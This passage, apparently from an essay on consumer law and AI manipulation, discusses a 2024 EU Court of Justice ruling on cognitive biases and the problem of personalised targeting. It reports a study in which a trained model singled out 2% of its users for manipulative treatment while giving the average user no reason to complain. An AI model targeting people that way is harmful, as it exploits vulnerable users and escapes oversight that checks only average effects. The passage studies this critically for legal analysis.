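Courts can also revise the standard as they learn more about how people think. In 2024 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a company that had offered customers personal loans together with unrelated insurance. An Italian court had asked whether the average consumer is a perfectly rational economic agent or someone subject to framing effects. The Court of Justice kept the usual description of the average consumer, but didn't rule out that cognitive biases may impair a person's decisions. It also held that offering the two products together was not automatically an unfair practice.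 A seller therefore can't defend a trick by saying that a perfectly rational customer would have seen through it, though a customer must show more than the presence of a bias to win a case.

An average is less useful when a system treats each person differently. Carroll and colleagues cite the legal scholar Lauren Willis, who argues that the usual tests of what a reasonable person would think fail when a company targets a specific individual at a specific moment. Such a company may produce so many versions of a message that it can't monitor or even recover them all. Williams and colleagues trained a model that singled out 2% of its users and gave the average user no reason to complain. The AI Act refers to the behaviour of "a person or a group of persons", which may allow a court to consider the people whom the system singled out, but the court would need records of what the system told them.
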